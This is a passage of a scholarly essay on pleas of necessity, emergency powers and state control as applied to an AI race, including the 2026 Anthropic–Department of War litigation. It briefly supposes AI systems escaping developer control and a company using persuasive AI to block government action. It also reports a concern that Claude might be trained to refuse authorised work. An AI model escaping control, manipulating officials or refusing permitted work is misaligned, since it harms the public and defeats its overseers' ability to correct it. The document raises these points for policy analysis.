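The second condition, the nature of the danger, has attracted more criticism. Walzer gives special weight to the survival of a political community. Suppose a government could save its small nation only by a measure that would kill far more people, spread across many countries that would all survive. If a community's survival outweighs any number of scattered deaths, the government may go ahead, a conclusion few people outside that nation would accept. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether enemies could invoke the doctrine too. A German officer in 1945 might sincerely have believed that his nation faced destruction. Allowing both sides to invoke the doctrine permits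 both to kill civilians. Restricting it to the just side hardly helps, because each side thinks it is just.

Critics also complain that Walzer condemns terrorism by non-state groups while allowing states to attack civilians in an emergency. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that the exemption has very tight limits and fits the value Walzer places on political community. This reply will satisfy only readers who share Walzer's view of communities. Igor Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's account too vague to accept as it stands, but thinks the main alternatives are also unattractive.

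Neu raises the objection most relevant to AI in *The supreme emergency of war*. Walzer applies the ideas of supreme emergency and dirty hands only to cases where a state intentionally kills innocent people. Neu thinks a state already faces a supreme emergency when it has moral reasons to do something that it foresees will kill innocent people, even if it does not intend their deaths. No AI developer intends to lose control of a system, but on Neu's view a government would still have to justify a course that it knew might lead to that outcome.

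### The legal test

International law has its own version of the plea, with more conditions. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 25, a state that breaks an obligation to other states may plead necessity only if:

1. its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
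2. the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
3. the obligation itself does not exclude the plea;
4. the state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

The plea fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the defence as one for a state that must breach an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". A country in danger may impose a smaller loss on another country, but it may not save itself by passing on an equal danger.

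The "only way" requirement applies literally, so the plea fails if the state had any lawful alternative, even one that was slower, more expensive or less convenient. Cooperation with other governments counts as an alternative. The state must also establish the peril objectively, and sincere fear is not enough. It need not be certain about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly supported its view. The state's own contribution to the situation bars the plea only if it was substantial.

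The British response to the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, comes close to meeting all the conditions for necessity. The ship ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, the government bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. It offered no legal argument, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else, and no government protested. The peril was visible from the shore, Britain had not caused it, and the bombing did the owners little further harm because the ship was already wrecked.

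A state cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law allows no departure, such as the ban on aggression. Separate rules govern armed force, so a government that bombed a rival's data centre would have to argue self-defence. Article 25 also does not cover whether danger lets a government override its own country's law, which is a matter of emergency powers.

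### The Danube dams

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997, in a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a joint system, with a power plant at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a dam at Nagymaros in Hungary. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and later that year abandoned Nagymaros. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Its scientists feared that the system would lower and pollute the groundwater, destroy the river's wildlife and damage the wells that provided two-thirds of Budapest's water.

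The court used an earlier draft of Article 25 and agreed that the draft's main conditions were already part of customary law. It readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, so a state can plead necessity even when its survival is not at stake.

The court held that Hungary had not established a peril, because uncertainty, however serious, could not do so by itself. Hungary had spent much of 1989 asking for more studies because the effects were uncertain, and a committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental ones. The court accepted that a peril far in the future can still be imminent if the state can establish now that its arrival is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". Hungary could not show this, because much of the damage depended on how the two countries would run the power plant, and they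 had not agreed on the rules.

Hungary also had other options. It could have dropped gravel in the river to slow erosion of its bed, purified river water for Budapest, or used its own dam to control some of the flow. The court accepted that purifying the water would have cost more, but the extra cost did not make the alternatives unavailable. The two governments were also still negotiating, and the talks might have produced a revised plan.

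Finally, the court held that Hungary had helped to bring about the state of necessity, if one existed. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed to speed the work up, but three months later it began suspending it. So even if the peril had been real and imminent, Hungary could not have relied on necessity. Hungary also accepted that it would still owe its partner compensation if its plea succeeded.

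Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the court did not apply the precautionary principle, which would have helped Hungary. The principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. The court's stricter approach protects the other party, which had built its half of the project because it relied on a promise. If any serious but unproven fear released a state from a treaty, states could rely on few treaties in a dangerous period.

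### The Manhattan Project

The hardest historical case for any doctrine of necessity is the American atomic bomb, because the scientists who began it had good reason to be afraid. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In March 1940 two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their figure was much too low, but it made the weapon look practical. They saw no effective shelter against it and thought the best defence was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb.

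A Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been as terrible a danger as Walzer's doctrine requires, but nobody in Britain or America knew how close it was. Germany had uranium, excellent physicists and a military research programme that began in 1939. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work, but the Allies did not learn this. The US Army took charge of the American effort that year. The leaders of that effort were right to take the threat seriously, given the evidence they had.

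The claim that an American bomb was the only way to meet the threat is weaker. Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that made heavy water for the German programme in February 1943, so sabotage was possible, though the Allies could not be sure of finding every site. An Allied bomb could protect against a German one only by deterring Hitler from using it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project for this reason, later doubted that Hitler would have been deterred. The project was a sensible precaution against a German bomb, but it would have been hard to prove that it was the only one available.

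Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In November the American intelligence mission Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. When Rotblat learned late in the year that the Germans had given up on the bomb, he asked to go home, and left on Christmas Eve. His superiors asked him not to tell colleagues why. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

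Rotblat thought the others stayed most often out of curiosity, to find out whether their calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and meant to argue about its future afterwards. Others feared for their careers. The project's leaders worried about the consequences of failure. They had spent close to $2 billion, mostly without the knowledge of Congress, and in March 1945 the presidential adviser James Byrnes warned Roosevelt that a failure would lead to investigations. The project had already begun to move away from its original purpose by May 1943, when a senior committee discussing targets preferred the Japanese fleet.

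The best defence of the later work is that ending the war with Japan quickly would save many lives, perhaps including Japanese ones. This argument is serious, but it is based on usefulness, not necessity. Walzer judged that there was no supreme emergency in the Pacific in 1945. Japan was close to defeat and did not threaten the world as Nazism had, and the United States could have offered terms short of unconditional surrender.

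A plea of necessity is valid only while the danger lasts. In 1842 the British envoy Lord Ashburton, settling a dispute over a British raid on an American ship, conceded that such a plea could hold only "for the shortest possible period". The Manhattan Project's leaders never had to show that the German threat still existed. By the time evidence arrived that it did not, the project had acquired new purposes, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had to judge for himself whether necessity still justified his work.

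### Which acts in an AI race need the plea

Defenders of an AI race tend to plead necessity for the race as a whole. This plea is almost impossible to assess because much of what a racing state does, such as building power stations, training engineers and guarding its laboratories against spies, needs no excuse. The state does need one if it hacks a rival's laboratory, breaks a treaty on AI testing, or trains a system that its own experts think might escape control and harm people worldwide. Each of these acts has its own alternatives and deadline, so the government has to defend each one separately.

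The first part of the legal test is easy to meet. If the environment around the Danube counts as an essential interest, a country's independence certainly does, and domination by a hostile state would be a grave peril to it.

### Distant threats and long preparation

The imminence requirement is much harder to meet. Under the International Court of Justice's standard, a government could rely on a danger several years away only if it could establish now that the danger was certain to arrive. No government can do this for a rival's decisive strategic advantage. It would have to show that the rival intends to build superintelligence, that the rival will succeed, and that the resulting lead will be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical state, which builds superintelligence because it sees a 20% chance that China otherwise will, would clearly fail this test.

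A defender can reply that this standard suits cases about rivers better than cases about weapons. The chip factories and power supplies for advanced AI take years to build, and once a rival has a decisive lead there may be nothing left to do. A state that waits until it is certain of the danger will already have lost. It is like Robinson's prisoner, who must act while the door is open. The Manhattan Project supports this reply, since the army took charge in 1942 and did not have a bomb until July 1945. If there had been a German bomb and the Americans had waited for proof of it, they would have been years too late.

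This is a good reply to the view that a distant danger can never justify anything. In morality, at least, the last chance to prevent a disaster matters more than its date, and a demand for certainty is too strict when the possible loss is a country's freedom. But the reply justifies less than its defenders need. Robinson's prisoner knows what his kidnapper intends and will learn nothing useful by waiting, whereas a government watching a rival's AI programme knows much less and could learn a great deal from another year of intelligence gathering, testing or talks.

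Most of the long preparation is also lawful. A state that fears being late can start building power stations today and wait until it knows more before deciding whether to run a dangerous system. The need to prepare early therefore does not excuse doing the wrongful part early. The reply is strongest in the final stage, if a government had solid evidence that a particular rival was about to succeed and that its own last chance to respond required a risky training run. Such a government might have a moral plea even without certainty, but it would have to drop that plea if the evidence changed, as the evidence about Germany did in 1944.

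Precaution does not rescue the defender either, because it applies equally to the danger of losing control of one's own system.

### Other ways, and other people's interests

The "only way" condition counts against racing as long as an agreement, the threat of sabotage, or better protection of model weights might work. A government may think these alternatives are slower and less reliable than winning, but Hungary took a similar view of gravel and water treatment, and its necessity plea failed. The state has to show that the alternatives would fail, and it can hardly do that without trying to negotiate.

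In the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues, writing about Iraq, that a state may go to war over the evil a regime is doing, but not over the evil it is capable of. Embargoes and inspections are easier to justify against a regime that has been aggressive or murderous before, because they lack war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He adds that a government is not morally allowed to be optimistic about the harm a war will do when it is imposing the risks on other people. Applied to AI, his argument favours restrictions on chips and inspections of data centres over any measure that might start a war. It also means that a government may not assume its own system will stay under control when a mistake would harm foreigners too.

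The second condition in Article 25 concerns those foreigners. A system that escaped control could harm countries that had no part in the race. That harm would be at least as grave as the one the racing state hoped to avoid, so the plea fails unless the chance of losing control is very low. The rival also has an essential interest. If the United States may break its obligations to China because a Chinese lead would endanger American independence, China can make the same argument about an American lead. Neither is Manton's less imperilled state, since each would escape the danger by putting the other in it.

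A defender may answer that the two cases differ because a democracy would use its advantage better than a dictatorship would. That may well be true, and is a reason to hope the democracy wins. But Article 25 has no exception for better governments, and the people of the losing country would have no way to make the winner behave well.

### Dangers a state helped to create

The last condition concerns self-made necessity, where a state pleads a danger it helped create. An AI race invites this objection, since Chinese and American planners have each cited foreign efforts as a reason for their own. If one government's race persuades another to join, the first cannot easily claim that the second left it no choice. It also cannot escape the objection by saying that private companies did the racing. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission" to the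 necessity it pleaded, and it looks like an omission if a government could have restrained companies but left them free to race.

The defender's first answer is that the rival would have raced anyway, so the state's own contribution was incidental. This answer depends on a guess about what the rival would have done. Suppose the rival had a 30% chance of racing if left alone and an 80% chance once it saw the state racing. When deciding whether to begin, the state could fairly cite only the 30% risk, because its own decision would add the other 50 percentage points.

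Tribunals have found such questions hard even when they had all the facts. After its economy collapsed in 2001, Argentina broke its promises to foreign investors and pleaded necessity. The tribunal in *CMS* (2005) rejected the plea because it found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E* (2006), another tribunal considering the same crisis found no proof of such a contribution and excused Argentina's breaches during a period of about 17 months. A dispute over who started an AI race would be harder to settle, because the evidence would be worse and the governments would have more to hide.

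The defender's better answer is that past mistakes should not leave people defenceless. If a man carelessly sets fire to his house, he may still break down a neighbour's gate to get his children out, because they are not to blame for the fire. Likewise, most of the citizens whom a hostile superintelligence would threaten did not start the AI race, so a rule that required their government to accept defeat because of its predecessor's mistakes would unfairly punish them.

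In such cases, Robinson proposed that criminal law judge the two acts separately, so that the man has a defence for breaking the gate but remains liable for starting the fire. For states this is fairer than Article 25, which takes the plea away entirely. A government that had helped to cause a race could still act in a real emergency if it met the other conditions. It would answer separately for helping to cause the emergency, by compensating those it had harmed and giving up the conduct that drew its rival in.

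Robinson's approach does not help a government that is still deciding whether to join an AI race. Such a government has not yet created the emergency, and it cannot justify creating one on the grounds that the emergency would then permit actions that are otherwise wrong.

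## Whether necessity can override ordinary law

Article 25 concerns what one state owes to others. A government that pleads necessity at home wants to be excused from its duties to its own citizens, courts and legislature. Often it doesn't need to be excused, because the law already provides for emergencies. Firefighters may break down doors, and many constitutions give ministers extra powers in a declared emergency. It is harder to defend the claim that officials may do what the law forbids, or what no law authorises, because the danger is so great. A president would be making that claim if he sent soldiers to take over an AI company's data centre without a statute authorising it.

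### Prerogative and the exception

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended prerogative, a ruler's power to act at his own discretion for the public good, without a law and sometimes against one. Locke argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are not always sitting, they have too many members to act quickly, and no law can foresee every accident. For example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The law against destroying houses exists to protect people, and enforcing it in that case would defeat its purpose.

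Locke left the people to judge whether a ruler had used prerogative for their good. If they disagreed with the ruler, they could only "appeal to heaven", meaning resist by force. That hardly helps someone with a complaint about a single bad order. Locke also saw that people trust good rulers with wide discretion, which bad successors then claim as a right. But he thought a legislature could limit prerogative by law without taking anything that rightfully belonged to the ruler, so the power should shrink as lawmakers learn what to expect.

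The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, went much further. *Political Theology* (1922) opens with his definition of the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He argued that a constitution cannot list in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what must be done to end it. Somebody has to decide both, and in Schmitt's view that person holds supreme power, whatever authority the constitution gives courts and parliaments.

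Schmitt was right that nobody can list every emergency in advance, but it doesn't follow that law can't limit emergency powers. A legislature can still decide beforehand who may declare an emergency, how long it may last, and who may end it. Schmitt could reply that a ruler with the army behind him can ignore these rules. That shows the ruler has the power to break the law, but it doesn't answer Locke's question of when he is justified in doing so.

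### Breaking the law in the open

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that courts and legislatures under pressure stretch ordinary rules to cover extraordinary acts, and that the stretched rules then remain in force. To prevent this, he proposed that an official who believes only an unlawful act can avert a catastrophe may commit it, but must then disclose it publicly and wait for others to judge. A legislature can pass an act of indemnity, a prosecutor can decline the case, a jury can acquit, or a president can pardon. Any of them may also refuse, and the official could go to prison.

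This is a public version of Walzer's dirty hands, in which the official must confess and face a real risk of punishment. That risk should make officials think hard about whether they have an alternative.

Abraham Lincoln came close to the model in 1861. Congress was not in session when the Civil War began, so he enlarged the army and navy without its approval and allowed the military to hold people without taking them before a judge. In July he told Congress that he had taken some of these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", out of public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military orders in August but did not pass a law on the detentions until March 1863. Lincoln maintained that the detentions had been legal anyway.

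His hedging points to the main weakness of Gross's proposal. Officials can nearly always find a lawyer to argue that the act was lawful, and they gain nothing by confessing if that argument might work. A frightened public is also a poor judge, particularly when the victims belong to a minority it dislikes. And the proposal depends on disclosure, which a classified AI project would delay for years.

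### Powers that expire

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a law that would give the government emergency powers to respond to terrorist attacks, but make those powers steadily harder to keep. The executive could act alone for about a week if the legislature was in session. After that, the powers would lapse unless legislators renewed them, by a larger majority each time.

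| Period | Approval needed | Votes if all 100 US senators take part |
|---|---|---|
| First week or so | None | 0 |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 |
| Next two months | 70% | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 |

After roughly half a year, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting against renewal. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the powers, so that those voting on renewal would have information the executive had not selected. He pointed to South Africa, where a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, and any later extension needs 60%.

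Critics worry that a small minority could end the powers while the danger was still real, or trade its votes for unrelated concessions. Ackerman accepted part of this risk because he was more afraid that legislators would keep renewing powers that were no longer needed. They rarely lose their seats for renewing an unnecessary power, but they may well lose them for ending one a week before an attack. The rising threshold for renewal corrects for that bias. It doesn't constrain what officials do during the first week, so courts are still necessary.

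### Legality or deference

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the idea that governments need to act outside the law in emergencies. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he criticizes the "legal black hole", where no law constrains the executive, but worries more about what he calls grey holes. In a grey hole, a detainee might get a hearing without seeing the evidence, before a panel that always accepts the minister's word. The hearing makes the detention look lawful without giving him any real chance to contest it. Dyzenhaus thinks legality requires officials to give reasons that an independent body can test, even in an emergency. The procedure may be faster or partly secret, as long as the body can still rule against the government.

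Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think judges are bad at reviewing emergency measures. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade liberty against security and that an emergency changes the right balance between them. The executive has the intelligence reports and can act within hours. Judges have neither advantage, and Posner and Vermeule see no evidence that they would balance the two better. They conclude that courts should defer heavily to the executive until the danger passes. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents far more than statutes do.

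Posner and Vermeule's point about information is strong, but it assumes that the executive is honest with the court. In *Korematsu* (1944) the US Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military danger required it to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army, and a federal court threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983 for that reason. Posner and Vermeule can fairly answer that judges in 1944 would probably not have stopped the policy whatever they had read. Still, the government would have found its case much harder to present if it had been required to show the court its evidence.

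### The steel seizure

All these positions bear on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading American case on a president who acts without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over pay, so President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The administration said that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger soldiers at the front.

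Truman had lawful options. The Taft-Hartley Act let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, though the union had already postponed the strike for over three months at his request. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property through the courts, but his lawyers called that route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The International Court of Justice later rejected a similar argument from Hungary.

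The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this seizure. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take private property at home to settle a labour dispute.

Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

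1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight" the result depends on events more than on theory.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress, and his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot touch.

Jackson put the seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when and how the government could take over private plants, and Truman had not used any of them. He also suspected that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

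Even on Locke's view Truman had a weak case, since Congress was sitting and could have acted. Chief Justice Fred Vinson gave the best defence of him in dissent, arguing that Truman had reported to Congress the next morning and promised to accept its decision, so he was only preserving the situation until Congress decided. Congress then did nothing. Under Ackerman's scheme that inaction would have ended the seizure within days, whereas on Vinson's reasoning the seizure could have continued indefinitely.

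The case also offers some evidence on whether courts are too slow for a crisis. The final ruling came less than eight weeks after the seizure. The workers then struck for 53 days, and the army had to close a large ammunition plant for lack of steel, but the war effort did not collapse, so the danger was real but the government had overstated it. Those who favour deference may add that Truman was very unpopular by then, and that the justices might have been less bold with a popular president.

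### Compelling an AI company

A president who wanted to make an AI company serve a state programme would most likely use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require a firm to fill defence orders before all others, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. A firm that wilfully refuses commits a crime. Because Congress has approved these powers, an order that stays within the act falls in Jackson's first category.

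The Defense Production Act would probably cover an order for priority access to a model the company already sells. An order to supply the model without the company's usual restrictions is more doubtful. The rules that implement the act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. The company would argue that its usage policy is a term of sale, and that a model retrained to drop its safeguards is a product it has never offered. The government could fall back on its broader power to allocate services, but no court has decided whether that power extends to such an order. If it doesn't, the president would be acting without authority from Congress, as Truman was when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

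In February 2026 the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the act in this way against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude since 2025 under a contract that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

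On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

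The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody has tested the act on an AI model. A plea of necessity would have been hard to sustain, because Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers who raised no such concerns. With willing suppliers, the government would not need to compel Anthropic. The plea would be much stronger if only one laboratory had a model needed to defend against some attack.

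Hegseth's ban on contractors is the part of the dispute that most resembles action outside the law. His lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Gross would have wanted Hegseth to admit this at the time and ask Congress for approval. Instead, the lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he had no power to order it.

### Two courts on one designation

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two statutes. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm in 2025.

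In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but compared its reasons with its conduct. The government's justification was that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, a claim set out in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government later dropped the claim, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The official who wrote the memorandum called Anthropic a hostile party, then two days later emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found no urgency that could excuse the government's failure to hear Anthropic before acting, and concluded that it had punished the company for its public criticism.

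Anthropic lost one claim before Judge Lin, the one based on *Youngstown*. It had argued that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and that a claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. *Youngstown* is therefore harder to use against a president who refuses to buy from a company than against one who seizes its plant.

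The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026), which heard the other challenge, declined in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department.

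The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas, in a majority opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why". The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malice.

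The majority's method was close to what Posner and Vermeule recommend. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a sensible argument for this deference in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agreed that national security cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

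That is a good reason to stop buying from the supplier, but it does less to excuse how the department made the designation. The appeals court agreed that the department had skipped steps the statute required, but called the error harmless. According to the account of Anthropic's petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority reasoned that following the steps would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If so, the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the less he has to listen, and a right to be heard becomes the sort of grey hole Dyzenhaus describes. The majority could answer that the company's training restrictions were never in dispute, so a hearing would have had little to correct.

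Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures.

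### When the threat has no clear end

Each of these theories assumes that an emergency ends. Gross expects officials to admit afterwards that they broke the law, and Posner and Vermeule expect judges to recover their confidence once the danger passes. Technological rivalry has no such end, because a country that leads in AI this year can lose its lead next year, and one that trails has even more reason to keep its special powers.

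Expiry dates on emergency powers have had mixed results in the United States. The Defense Production Act's deadline did remove its harshest powers, since Congress let the powers to seize property and control wages and prices lapse in 1953, but Congress has repeatedly renewed the power to issue priority orders. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 works less well, because the president can renew an emergency each year without Congress's approval, and Congress in practice needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop him. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

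Short deadlines can fail in the same way if the executive controls renewal. In May 2025 the Energy Department used a 90-day emergency order to keep a Michigan coal plant from closing, then kept issuing new ones. *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit eventually struck down an order for the plant and refused to reconsider on 4 December 2026.

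Ackerman's rising majorities would be a stronger check, though perhaps not on this subject. In March 2024 the House of Representatives voted 352 to 65, or 84% in favor, to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Fear of China might lead legislators to meet an 80% threshold repeatedly, which would make the powers permanent in practice without legislators ever having debated them as permanent law.

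Locke's reasons for prerogative suggest a better answer. He allowed rulers to act without law because legislatures are slow and some dangers are sudden. A rivalry that lasts for years is not sudden, and Congress has had time to consider it since at least November 2024, when its own commission proposed a crash programme to build AGI. If the state needs a standing power to compel AI companies, it can seek one through ordinary legislation, with limits and a right of appeal. Emergency powers could then be kept for events that move faster than a legislature, such as thieves copying a model's weights or a system spreading beyond its developer's control. A law could tie each power to the event that triggers it and let it lapse within days unless Congress votes to continue it.

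## Order as a justification for state control

An appeal to necessity works only while the danger lasts, so it is a poor basis for controlling a technology over decades. A government that wants lasting control can appeal instead to order, meaning basic safety, trust and predictable rule within a state or between states. Providing order is a government's everyday job. If advanced AI threatens order, the argument goes, controlling AI is part of that job and doesn't require claiming an emergency.

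### Why order comes first

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in Paris, where he had fled as England moved towards civil war. He asked how people would live without a common power to keep them in check. He thought people were roughly equal because even a weak person can kill a strong one, by stealth or with help, so nobody is safe. People attack first because they fear attack. They have little reason to plant crops that a neighbour may seize, or to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Hobbes proposed that everyone agree to obey one ruler or assembly strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

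Hobbes thought sovereign power had to be undivided, because a king who controlled the army and a parliament that controlled the money could go to war with each other, as he believed they had in England. *Sovereign AI* (2025) suggests in passing that Hobbes's indivisible authority could mean a state-controlled AI system. But Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, a limit that suits those who apply his ideas to AI less well.

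The English philosopher Bernard Williams took up the argument in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He called the securing of "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation" the first political question. A society has to answer this question before any other, since a court can't settle who owns a field while armed gangs decide who may enter it. Williams added that the question must be answered continually, and that the state must not become part of the problem it exists to solve. He therefore also required a state to justify its power to each person subject to it, a requirement he called the basic legitimation demand.

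Calling order "first" means that it comes first in sequence. A hospital needs electricity before it can treat anyone, but that doesn't justify spending its whole drug budget on generators. Similarly, a government that has secured order can't settle every later argument about liberty or cost by saying that order comes first.

### From order to control of AI

The case for state control of AI adds a claim about technology to Hobbes's claim about politics:

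1. Order needs a body that no private party can overpower.
2. Advanced AI could give a private party the power to overpower the state.
3. So the state must control advanced AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralising AI development may be crucial for governments to keep control of society and their monopoly on violence.

The claim about what order needs is sound, but a state can maintain order alongside a powerful private body if it keeps the means to overrule that body. In 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the *legitimate* use of force in a territory. A state can meet that definition without owning every weapon. By 1803 the East India Company, a British trading firm, had a private army of nearly 200,000 men. Order in Britain survived because the company needed a charter that Parliament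 could refuse to renew, and because its directors were subject to British courts. Parliament put the company under government supervision in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. Indian rulers had no such power over the company, and it conquered many of them.

Whether AI could remove those means depends on speed and secrecy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a private group could build an automated military from scratch. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, and if it costs about as much to run as it does now, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. According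 to estimates based on limited data, full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. Officials might not notice this acceleration, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

But physical power takes longer to build than software. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, even a superhuman system might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and permits. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that, of the organisations that might build AGI first, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor and seize the company. This argument holds only if the government notices in time and its leaders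 are still willing to act, which a company with highly persuasive AI might prevent.

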